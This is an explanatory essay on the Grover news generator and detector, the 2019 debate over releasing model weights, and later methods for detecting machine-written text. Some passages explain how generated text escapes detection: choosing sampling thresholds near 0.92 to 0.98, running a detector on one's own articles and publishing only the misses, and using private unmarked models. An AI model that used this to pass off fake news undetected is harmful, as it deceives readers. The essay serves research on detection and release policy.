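# Grover and the argument that releasing text generators helps detect fake text

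## How Grover wrote fake news and recognised it

Grover is a computer program that writes news articles and can also judge whether a person or a machine wrote an article. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it in 2019, when researchers had begun to worry that such programs would make false news cheap to produce. That February, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a text coherently for a page or more, but had withheld the full version. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles first among possible malicious uses. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave as a reason for releasing Grover that it wrote the most convincing fake articles and was also the best at detecting them.

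### Language models and detectors

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The model calculates the probabilities using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights. Training runs the model over a large amount of text and adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. To write text with a language model, a program draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and recalculates the probabilities for the word after that. This process is called sampling, and a model used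 this way is called a generator.

A detector is a program that judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Zellers and colleagues report only accuracy, which is the share of all verdicts that are right. They don't report recall, the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags, or the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of text, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of human texts correctly cleared, so an accuracy of 92% could mean a recall of 92% with 8% false positives, or a recall of 99% with 15%.

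### The generator

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Grover-Base with 124 million weights, Grover-Large with 355 million, and Grover-Mega with 1.5 billion. The team trained it on RealNews, a 120-gigabyte set of articles they assembled from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The articles come from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexes. Those used for training run from December 2016 to March 2019, and the team kept articles from April 2019 for testing.

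Grover differs from GPT-2 mainly in how users control its output. GPT-2 continues whatever text a user supplies, which is awkward for a propagandist, who needs an article that pushes a particular claim, or for someone after advertising money, who needs one that people will click on. Grover treats an article as five fields: the domain of the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. During training, the team split each article's fields at random into two groups for the model to predict in turn, and often left some fields out. As a result, Grover can produce any one field from whichever others the user fills in.

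In the paper's running example, the user supplies a domain, a date and a headline announcing a link between vaccines and autism. Grover writes the body, then an author's name, then a new headline that suits the body better. The body sounds like a health reporter's prose throughout. It describes an invented study by the University of California San Diego and the Centers for Disease Control that found a more than fivefold increase in the risk of autism, yet several paragraphs later one of the study's supposed authors recommends the vaccine because it lowers that risk by a third.

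Zellers and his co-authors measured the value of the extra fields by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Supplying the fields lowered Grover's perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and Grover-Mega reached 8.7 on the April articles. GPT-2 models of the same size as the two smaller Grover models were more than five points worse, possibly because their training text was not all news. This disadvantage may also affect the later comparison of GPT-2 and Grover as detectors.

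The claim that people trust Grover's articles is based on a rating study. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored articles from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness. Three workers read each article, and the study used 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, articles Grover wrote from the same headlines and other details, human-written propaganda, and Grover's rewrites of that propaganda. Real news scored higher than Grover's news. Grover's rewrites of propaganda, however, scored higher than the originals, with trustworthiness rising from 2.19 to 2.42, a statistically significant difference.

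The workers rated whether each article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which affects how much their scores mean. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suspected that style explained the higher scores, and that a person who wrote propaganda in the manner of the New York Times would get the same benefit. One of the paper's examples fits that explanation. An article against water fluoridation from the site Natural News scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's version, written in the style of the Huffington Post, scored 2.7, although it warns readers about a "fluoride vaccine". The workers did not have to guess whether a machine had written the articles, so the study measures credibility and leaves open how well people can spot machine text.

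### The detection experiment

Zellers and colleagues treat detection as a contest between an adversary who generates false stories and a verifier who tries to tell them from real ones. The verifier has unlimited real news but only a limited number of the adversary's articles, like a platform that has blocked an account and kept its posts.

The team had Grover write new bodies for 10,000 articles from April 2019, using their headlines and other details. Another 10,000 articles from that month served as the human-written examples. Of these 20,000 articles, the team used 10,000 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 8,000 for testing, with equal numbers of human-written and Grover-written articles in each set.

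To turn Grover into a detector, the team placed a special marker at the end of each article and took the model's final internal state at that point, a list of numbers computed from the whole text. An added layer used those numbers to classify the article as human or machine-written. The team then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the 10,000 labelled articles. The generator had trained for 800,000 steps, and the detector started from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, taken at step 700,000. The team chose the earlier checkpoint to keep the overlap between detector and generator small. A NeurIPS reviewer found it unclear how this would do so. The doubt was reasonable, because a detector and generator of the same size shared seven eighths of the generator's training run. A defender facing a stranger's private model could not count on having a detector that shared so much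 of its training.

The other detectors were GPT-2 in its two smaller sizes; BERT, a model that reads text in both directions at once and is usually strong at classification, in two sizes, with extra training on RealNews; and FastText, a much simpler program that works from short word sequences. Each detector was tested on two tasks. In the first, it judged single articles. In the second, it received a real and a machine-written article with the same headline and details, and had to rate the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written. The paired task was easier (97.4% against 92.0% for Grover-Mega on its own output), which suggests that the detectors were better at ranking articles than at choosing a cutoff score for calling one machine-written. The single-article figures are the ones that matter in practice, because a suspect article doesn't come with a matching real one for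 comparison.

| Detector | Weights | Accuracy (%) against the 1.5B Grover generator | Against 355M | Against 124M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5B | 92.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355M | 80.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 73.1 | 75.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 |
| Grover-Base | 124M | 70.1 | 80.0 | 89.2 |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 67.2 | 76.6 | 84.1 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 66.2 | 71.9 | 83.5 |
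| FastText | 11M | 63.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

Guessing would score 50. For each pairing of generator and detector, the team tried six settings of the generator's sampling rule and reported the lowest of the detector's six scores.

The paper's headline comparison, 92% for Grover against 73% for the best alternative, sets a detector of 1.5 billion weights against one of 340 million. The team tested no rival with 1.5 billion weights (OpenAI was sharing the GPT-2 of that size only with partners), so the experiment doesn't show how a rival of equal size would have scored. A fair comparison is possible at about 355 million weights, where Grover scored 80.8 on text from the largest generator, BERT 73.1 and GPT-2 70.1. Another version of the paper gives 79.5 for Grover, 70.1 for GPT-2 and 68.0 for BERT on the same test. In both versions Grover leads by about 8 to 12 points, which is a real advantage but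 much smaller than the headline gap of 19. The rest of that gap appears only when the detector is as large as the generator, and at that size it has both greater capacity and a training run shared with the generator.

Zellers and colleagues use "neural fake news" to mean false articles that a language model writes for someone who means to deceive. They also conclude that Grover detects it "even when the generator is much larger", but their results for this are modest. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, Grover-Large got about four articles in five right (80.8%, or 79.5% in the other version) and Grover-Base about seven in ten (70.1% or 71.3%). Both models did well better than chance but fell far short of 92%.

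These results assume that the detector trains on 5,000 articles from the same generator it will face. In a further test, the team gave the detector only a few articles from Grover-Mega and did not tell it the generator's sampling setting. With these examples alone, accuracy stayed around 50%. When the team added articles from Grover-Large, between 16 and 256 examples from Grover-Mega were enough for about 78%. Accuracy returned to 92% as the share of Grover-Mega articles grew, and reached 98% with still more examples. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers gave a range of 92 to 97%, "depending on assumptions made about the adversary".

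### Why the text gives itself away

A language model learns to predict the next word in texts that people wrote, but when it generates text, it predicts each word from those it has already written. An odd word therefore makes further odd words more likely, and the text can drift away from anything in the training data. Researchers call this exposure bias because training never exposes the model to its own output.

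The odd words come largely from what Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call the unreliable tail of the probability distribution. It contains tens of thousands of words that are each very unlikely but whose combined probability is too high. If the tail holds 4% of the total probability, a generator that samples from the whole distribution will draw from it once every 25 words on average, or about 20 times in a 500-word article. Sampling this way from an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 soon produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a scientist who quotes them as saying "Lunch, marge."

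Zellers and colleagues plotted Grover-Mega's perplexity word by word for human articles and its own. After the first word, human articles were more predictable to the model than its own freely sampled ones, and the gap widened as the articles went on.

Researchers disagree about whether such drift builds up. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave models human-written openings in place of the models' own and checked how much better the continuations became. The continuations improved somewhat, but the damage from the models' own openings was limited and did not seem to grow during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) presents a formal measure of accumulated error and experiments in which errors do accumulate. Detection probably doesn't depend on which is right, because both studies find some difference, and even a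 small, constant difference per word adds up to strong evidence over a long article.

The usual remedy for drift is nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced. At each step the generator keeps the nucleus, the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$. It discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws the next word from the set. Suppose the next word is "London" with probability 0.50, "Paris" with 0.30 and "Brussels" with 0.17, while thousands of others share the last 0.03. With $p=0.96$ the nucleus is those three cities. When the probabilities are more even, the nucleus may hold hundreds of words.

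But the cut is itself detectable, because people do use words from the tail. If each word of a human text falls inside the nucleus with probability $p$, then all $n$ words of it do so with probability

$$p^n$$

With $p=0.96$, the chance that every word of a human-written text falls inside the nucleus is about 1.7% for 100 words and about one in a billion for 500. For an article written by nucleus sampling, it is 100% at any length. If a detector could reconstruct the nucleus exactly, a single word outside it would therefore show that a human wrote the article, and several hundred words with none outside it would almost prove that a machine did. This fits the team's finding that longer articles were easier to classify.

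The formula treats words as independent, which they are not, and assumes that people pick tail words as often as the model's probabilities imply. The assumption about frequency holds up fairly well. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia text through five open models and counted the words that nucleus sampling could never have produced. On average, these made up 3.9% of words at $p=0.95$ and 8.0% at $p=0.9$. The formula implies 5% and 10%, but a nucleus usually overshoots its threshold a little, and across their tests the share of excluded human words closely followed the probability actually cut off. They warn, however, that exclusions can depend on one another, so a rate per word is not enough to calculate the odds for a passage. The number of tail words might range from none in a routine market report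 to a dozen in an article full of unusual names. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how fast the odds shrink.

Both high and low values of $p$ can therefore leave traces in generated text. With $p$ at 1 the text drifts, and with $p$ set low the missing tail becomes conspicuous. When Zellers and colleagues varied the threshold for Grover-Mega, detection was hardest roughly between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the detector. They explain Grover's lead by the fact that the generator's own probabilities determine where the tail is cut off, which makes the cutoff easier to detect with a model that has nearly the same probabilities than with BERT, which models text differently. The project page, *Grover* (2019), by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, describes this as a generator's familiarity with "its own habits, quirks, and traits".

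Some evidence supports the explanation. BERT-Large was least accurate at a considerably lower threshold than Grover-Large, as one would expect if BERT gained little from the missing tail. But the explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody examined what the fine-tuned classifier had learned. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the section on how a model tells human from machine text does not meaningfully explain it.

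Later work leaves little doubt that detection depends heavily on the sampling rule. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) tested leading detectors on text generated by a single model under 37 sampling settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, scores fell from 0.99 to 0.01 in some settings. At 0.01, a detector ranks almost every pair of human and machine texts the wrong way round. Grover's tests varied only the threshold $p$, over six values from 0.9 to 1, so they show which setting was hardest to detect only within that narrow range.

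Drift and truncation both concern word choice, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence". A person who doubts the article about vaccines can check whether the San Diego study exists, or notice that its author ends up recommending the vaccine. Grover's classifier doesn't look anything up, and it would rely on the same statistical traces even if every sentence in the article were true.

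## The argument for releasing Grover and the comparison with software flaws

In the spring of 2019 OpenAI and the Grover team each had a text generator with 1.5 billion weights and had to decide who should get it. OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing smaller versions first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI published versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the model under contract. OpenAI's standard agreement barred them from passing it on, asked for an update every four weeks, and gave OpenAI 30 days to review any paper for safety before submission.

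The Grover team released its models faster than OpenAI released GPT-2. Their paper came out in May, along with an online demo that anyone could use. GeekWire, a technology news site, used the demo to generate a story about Microsoft buying Nintendo and called the result "eerily realistic", although the price changed halfway through. In June the team published the code and the weights of the two smaller models. Researchers who wanted Grover-Mega had to fill in a form, and more than 30 teams received it. On 17 September the team dropped the form and let anyone download Grover-Mega, well before OpenAI released the GPT-2 of the same size. They reasoned that several months had passed, other large models were public, and people outside research had little use for a model that was expensive to run. Access to the RealNews articles still required a form.

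### Zellers's argument

Zellers made the case for release in his essay for The Gradient in July 2019, while the form was still in use. It rests on these premises:

1. Grover poses little danger for now. Its articles fall short of human quality, and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message.
2. Copying is cheap, so a serious adversary would train a larger model instead of using Grover.
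3. Research on defence needs the weights. Researchers have to study attacks with the strongest generator available, and Grover's weights, once fine-tuned, are also the best detector.

From these he concludes that locking up research models might make the threat worse.

The paper puts the cost of training Grover-Mega at $25,000, for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's AI chips. The essay says $35,000. The paper separately lists $10,000 for collecting the articles, which would explain the difference.

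The second premise is in some tension with the third. If serious propagandists train larger models of their own, Grover's release gives them little, but defenders then have to use Grover against a larger generator that they have never seen. Zellers's best evidence that Grover can detect text from unfamiliar models is that it flagged 96% of news articles written by GPT-2 without having trained on any. But GPT-2 had the same architecture as Grover and was no larger, so this is weak evidence about the models he was most worried about. The first premise supports releasing a generator only while it is still fairly weak, and Zellers himself wrote that the true danger lay in bigger models.

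He also considered a compromise, letting researchers query a model without seeing its weights. He thought this would either fail to stop malicious use or get in the way of research on defence. Companies have since adopted much of this compromise. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes access through an interface to the developer's servers, where outsiders can query a model and sometimes fine-tune it while the developer tracks what they do. Such an interface could have supplied the 5,000 Grover articles that the team's detectors trained on, but not Grover's weights as the starting point for a detector. The third premise is therefore much stronger if a good detector has to be built from the generator than if some other model will do.

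The form had problems too. Solaiman calls restrictions on downloadable models unreliable, because researchers can pass the files to colleagues and the developer cannot fully track who has them, though a form is still a barrier. Zellers complained that vetting took time and that his team had made up the rules alone, while another group with a larger generator might choose quite different ones. He wanted shared norms that would encourage full reproducibility and discourage people from releasing attacks without defences. He tentatively suggested that researchers could study the code of a smaller model in a public repository, and reviewers could then vote on releasing the trained weights. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting a researcher once and then granting access to several models on the same terms, an idea borrowed from the sharing of genetic data.

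### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI accepted that large generators help with detection, but objected in the report by Solaiman and colleagues that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". A propagandist can use a generator as soon as it is released, whereas a detector helps only where somebody runs it and it can recognise the text.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Stanford student Eric Zelikman had argued against releasing the full GPT-2 to the public. He supported publishing the smaller version and thought OpenAI could probably share the full one with some non-profit institutions under contract. He worried less about articles than about astroturfing, in which masses of short comments are used to fake grassroots support. This is a difficult case for Grover's defenders because short texts are the hardest to classify. Zelikman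 conceded that governments and large companies could build their own version, and he expected a copy to appear online within months. He hoped that keeping the full model from the public would give lawmakers some time.

OpenAI used its nine months partly to watch online forums. It saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but most had little technical skill, and it found no working code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not observe states or sophisticated criminals this way. By November it had come to agree with part of Zellers's position, that keeping the model obscure was no longer a valid strategy because motivated actors could replicate it anyway.

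### What both sides borrowed from computer security

Much of this debate used terms from computer security. The Grover paper presents the model as an exercise in threat modelling, in which defenders consider what could go wrong from an attacker's point of view and look for ways to prevent it. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that "we have to be one step ahead of potential misuse", and the site compared this to security staff attacking their own systems to find weak points. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another security term.

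The term comes from vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first tells the company that makes it. The company writes a patch, a small code change that removes the flaw, and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the details. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this usually favours defenders in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Companies can often produce a patch within weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so secrecy would not have protected anyone for long.

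Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the same reasoning holds for AI research. They propose a list of factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more, and discuss Grover as one example. Their most important concept is counterfactual possession, the extent to which attackers or defenders would have had the knowledge without its publication.

Zellers's point about cost bears on how much the release helped attackers. A government with its own AI researchers could have trained something like Grover, so the release gave it little. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. They argue that a release most helps people who can use a model but can't build one, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". A small spam business in 2019 might have been in this zone. Releasing the weights especially helps people who can't pay for training,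 and releasing the code helps people who couldn't have written it.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, a team at Brown University published a copy of it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stress in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate many of OpenAI's results, and they put the cost at about $50,000. They adapted Grover's published code to GPT-2's training objective, kept Grover's settings largely as they were, and used computing provided by Google. The copy therefore shows how easy replication was once another team had published working code for a model of that size, which is a weaker claim than the one it was meant to prove. Gokaslan and colleagues also cited Grover's detection results as a reason to publish, so both the code and the argument from Grover's release contributed to the public release of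 a second large generator, this one for text of every kind.

Researchers often add that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each team can use earlier releases to justify its own, as happened in 2019. The Brown team pointed to Grover when it released its model in August, and the Grover team pointed to the other large models already public when it released Grover-Mega to everyone in September.

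Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and were the defenders most likely to make the same discoveries without Grover's release. University groups probably gained more from the released weights. Grover added little as a public warning because OpenAI had already raised the alarm in February. Anyone could learn from the paper alone that a generator can detect its own text.

Grover was easier to direct than GPT-2. The team's code could generate articles on a graphics processor, but training the detector required a pod of Google's specialised chips. Someone with modest equipment could therefore run the generator more easily than they could adapt the detector to a new generator. Attackers can also run the detector on their own articles and publish only those it misses.

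Researchers have tested Grover as a defence against fake text. Solaiman and colleagues describe a test by Adelani and colleagues, who used it to detect fake Amazon reviews written by a fine-tuned GPT-2 and reached 97% accuracy. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute tried it on extremist text, also from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Grover missed most of the machine-written text but correctly identified nearly all the human writing. OpenAI's report concludes that if Grover flags even one or two per cent of an account's posts, there is reason to suspect a language model. This holds only if the false-positive rate is well below one per cent, and "near-100%" accuracy on human text is too imprecise a figure to establish that. Neither trial involved catching a real disinformation campaign.

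The comparison with software flaws is weakest on whether a fix exists. Once a company corrects a faulty line of code, the old attack fails on every updated machine, and the attacker has to find another flaw. Nobody can patch the weakness that fake news exploits, which is that readers trust text that sounds like journalism. A detector leaves that weakness in place and only estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It can mistake either for the other, and it can lose accuracy when attackers change the generator or its settings.

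Grover's detector also judges whether a machine wrote an article, while readers care whether the article is true. People can write propaganda, and automated news can be accurate. Zellers and colleagues point out that some sites in RealNews publish automated reports from templates, and that Grover can imitate them convincingly. A platform that removed all machine-written text would remove the accurate reports along with the imitations.

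Software updates are cheap to distribute, but fixes for physical flaws can be expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a flaw in locks that a researcher with a computer security background published in 2003. He showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in every affected building. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

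Detectors fall somewhere between these cases. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as YouTube scans uploaded videos for pornography, with people checking the results in case the software flags real news. A few large platforms could do this centrally. Private messages, email and small websites have no central point where text could be scanned, and creating one could require surveillance and a lot of computing, and could lead to false alarms about ordinary conversations.

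Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in computer security. They don't weigh the factors against one another or give a verdict on Grover, and they leave out the other benefits of open science. Judged by their factors, the harm from Grover itself looks small to medium at most, and the defensive gain looks small too. Zellers's argument could still hold, since he never claimed that Grover was dangerous. But the record of software disclosure gives it little support, because that record depends on flaws being fixed, and Grover's release could not provide a fix.

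The analogy with software flaws fits a case from 2026 better. That April, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses this programme, called Project Glasswing. Like Grover's form, it gave vetted users access first, but these users could patch the flaws they found.

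### Detection as a condition of release

Zellers wanted generators released so that other people could build detectors from them. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) instead propose a law requiring any organisation that develops a model for public use to demonstrate a reliable detector for its output before releasing it, and then to offer that detector to the public free of charge.

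Knott and colleagues argue that text alone gives fewer clues as generators improve, so reliable detection will depend on preparing the generator for it. A developer can build in a watermark, a hidden pattern in the generated text that a detector can look for. Or it can keep a private log of everything the model generates and compare suspect texts against it, much as universities check essays for plagiarism. Only the developer can set up these methods, so Knott and colleagues hold the developer responsible for doing so.

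Both methods suit a company that runs its model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can write text that never enters the company's log, and Solaiman notes that downloading also makes it easier to disable safety controls. Knott and colleagues would apply their rule to open models too, but expect it to be harder to enforce.

Grover came with a detector, so it would have formally met the condition, but it is unclear whether 92% accuracy on Grover's own text counts as reliable. Knott and colleagues leave the acceptable error rate to those who interpret the law, but they want developers to test detectors on unseen material and show that they work against current evasion methods.

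European law now does part of this. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form and to make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 December as the deadline for systems that were already on the market.

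The code of practice is voluntary, but the Commission has judged it an adequate way to comply. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes their commitments for text. They must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The code calls for at least two layers of marking for most other content, but plain text can't carry metadata, so one layer is enough. Signatories must also provide a detection tool, in principle free of charge, and make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that users don't have to try each company's tool.

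This is close to what Knott and colleagues asked for, but with some large gaps. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code lists watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable methods and limits access to specialists, so the public may not get the tool for text described in the 2023 proposal. Slaughter and May, another law firm, adds that tools for detecting AI content stripped of its marking remain optional, because the code treats them as too immature to meet the Act's standards. Grover's detector is of this optional kind, since it looks for traces that nobody put there on purpose. A propagandist who runs an unmarked model on private hardware leaves only those traces, so the detectors that the code requires would have no mark to detect.

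## Whether the best detector has to be the generator

Zellers's case for release combined the claim that a model that writes well will also be good at detecting machine-written text with the claim that defenders need the weights of the generator they face. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Defenders would then need a strong model, but it wouldn't have to be the propagandist's, and good detection results would give a developer little reason to publish any particular generator.

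### The tests of 2019

Grover's accuracy on its own articles can't help us choose between the capability claim and the access claim, because Grover was both the strongest news generator in the experiment and the source of the articles. Its 96% accuracy on news by GPT-2 is more useful, because the detector was not trained on GPT-2's output. That result fits the capability claim and counts against the access claim. But GPT-2's articles may have been easier to detect because GPT-2 had not specialised in news, and Zellers and colleagues don't report the sampling settings.

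The team nevertheless concluded that a detector needs an "inductive bias" like the generator's, meaning similar built-in tendencies in how it learns from text. Their main evidence was that BERT lost to Grover, even though BERT usually beats left-to-right models at classification. They also cited an earlier test in which GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, beat BERT-Base at detecting GPT's text. They suggested that the traces of generation may show up best in a model that processes text from left to right, as generators do.

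OpenAI's results of November 2019 cast doubt on the idea that the best detector has to be the generator. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect GPT-2's text. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT that learns by filling in blanks and does not generate text. Its architecture differs from GPT-2's, and it divides text into different tokens. They tested it on 5,000 passages from web pages and 5,000 from GPT-2, each 510 tokens long. It reached about 95% accuracy on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, although even the larger version of RoBERTa has only 356 million parameters.

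OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-2 to detect its own output, and RoBERTa consistently did better than a GPT-2 of equal size. OpenAI called this "in part contrary to the findings of GROVER" and explained that a model that doesn't have to generate text can use the words on both sides of each position. This is a better test than Grover's of whether the best detector has to be the generator, because it compares detectors of equal size and includes a strong alternative to the generator.

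Two further results suggest that the best detector need not be the generator. OpenAI used the largest GPT-2 as a detector without extra training, by setting a threshold on the total probability it gave a text. This method was 83 to 85% accurate when the generator had sampled only from the 40 most likely words. A simple classifier that weighed single words and word pairs was 93 to 97% accurate on the same kind of text. But a threshold on total probability is a crude use of the model's weights, and checking whether every word was among the 40 most likely would probably have worked much better.

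A detector's performance depended heavily on its training samples. A detector that OpenAI trained on top-40 text from the largest GPT-2 scored about 99% on similar text, but only about 50% on text sampled from the same model's full distribution. When OpenAI trained the detector on nucleus samples instead, it scored between 94 and 97% on all four sizes of GPT-2 under all three sampling methods. A developer can publish samples without publishing weights. OpenAI did this in May 2019, releasing output from all four sizes of GPT-2 six months before it released the largest model.

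### What each kind of detector needs

| Kind of detector | What a defender needs | Are the generator's weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Samples of machine-written text, and usually an open model to fine-tune | No |
| Probability test with a substitute model | Word probabilities from some open model | No |
| Probability test with the generator itself | Word probabilities from that generator | Yes, unless its developer supplies the probabilities |
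| Prompted model | Access to a strong general model | No |

The M4 benchmark showed that defenders could catch a closed generator if they had enough of its writing to train a classifier. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected about 148,000 human and machine texts in seven languages. The machine texts came from six generators, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept private. The detectors used only the text. After training on ChatGPT's output, RoBERTa classified research abstracts with 100% accuracy and Wikipedia articles with 99.7%.

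Results were much worse when the generator changed. Wang and colleagues trained five detectors on one generator at a time and tested them on others. Each did best on the generator it had trained on. The hardest case was BLOOMz, an open model that its developers had fine-tuned mainly for language-processing tasks. When detectors were trained on BLOOMz and tested on another generator, or the reverse, most accuracy scores were at or below 50%, usually because the detectors mistook machine text for human text. GPTZero, a commercial detector that the team used without modification, caught between 0 and 7.6% of BLOOMz's texts, depending on the subject.

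Other changes of generator barely reduced accuracy. Detectors trained on text from Cohere, a commercial generator, were about as accurate on ChatGPT's text, and vice versa. A detector trained on ChatGPT's answers from March 2023 caught 99.8% of those from September. M4 therefore supports a weaker form of the access claim, that defenders benefit from having output from the generator they face or a similar one. They can get that output by running the model if they have its weights, or through a paid account if the model is commercial. If a propagandist uses a private model, defenders may have only the articles they have already caught.

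Probability tests need no samples for training. In the version called the curvature test, a program changes a few words of a text and checks how much less probable the text becomes. Machine-written text tends to lose more probability than human text, because the generator had already favoured likely words. If $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_k$ are $k$ altered versions, the score is

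$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

and a high score suggests a machine. The method was designed to take $p$ from the suspected generator, which is the one arrangement that really does require access to it. In practice a defender often doesn't know which generator to suspect.

In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues replaced the generator's probabilities with another model's. They tried 23 models as detectors on text from 15 generators, using 300 human and 300 machine texts for each test. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

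Among fully trained models, the best detector across different generators was OPT-125M, a small open model from Facebook. Its AUC was on average 0.07 below what the generators achieved on their own text. On ChatGPT's text, where only OpenAI could run the original test, it scored 0.81, while OPT-6.7B, a model from the same family with more than 50 times as many weights, scored 0.58. Partly trained models did even better, with early versions of Pythia-160M coming within 0.05 of self-detection on average. For each Pythia model that the team examined closely, the final version was the worst detector.

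Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to how widely a model spreads its probability. A large, fully trained model gives high probability to human writing too, and relatively low probability to text from smaller generators, so the difference that the test relies on shrinks or reverses. A small model gives higher scores to machine text from generators its own size or larger. For this kind of test, the capability claim is wrong. The access claim has a little truth in it, since defenders with the generator's weights would have gained a small advantage. On text from OPT-6.7B, the generator itself scored 0.91, its relatives 0.87 to 0.89, and the smallest GPT-Neo, from another developer, 0.86.

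Two methods from 2024 made probability tests more practical. Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao and colleagues, doesn't need the altered texts. At each position, it compares the log-probability of the actual word with the average for words a model would draw there, given the same preceding text. If the actual words are more probable than expected over the whole text, it flags the text as machine-written. Binoculars, by Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides this by how improbable the other model's predictions at the same positions are under the first. The division corrects for odd subjects, which make any continuation look improbable. A low ratio suggests a machine wrote the text.

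Both methods run on openly released models because they need probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, which commercial services seldom provide. This is a reason to have some good open models available, and Zellers could fairly have cited it in favour of release. But neither method requires the developer of a new generator to release that generator.

### How Pangram trains its detector

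All these tests, from 2019 to 2024, are outdated as measures of accuracy because the generators they used are far weaker than today's. The detector from Pangram Labs, a Brooklyn company, is a better guide to current classifiers, and researchers often use it as a standard of comparison.

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a method they call hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. They train a first classifier and run it on a large body of human writing to find texts that it wrongly flags as AI-generated. For each one, they have a language model write a "mirror", a text of similar subject and length. They add both to the training data and retrain. Because the two texts share a topic, the classifier has to learn from differences in the writing.

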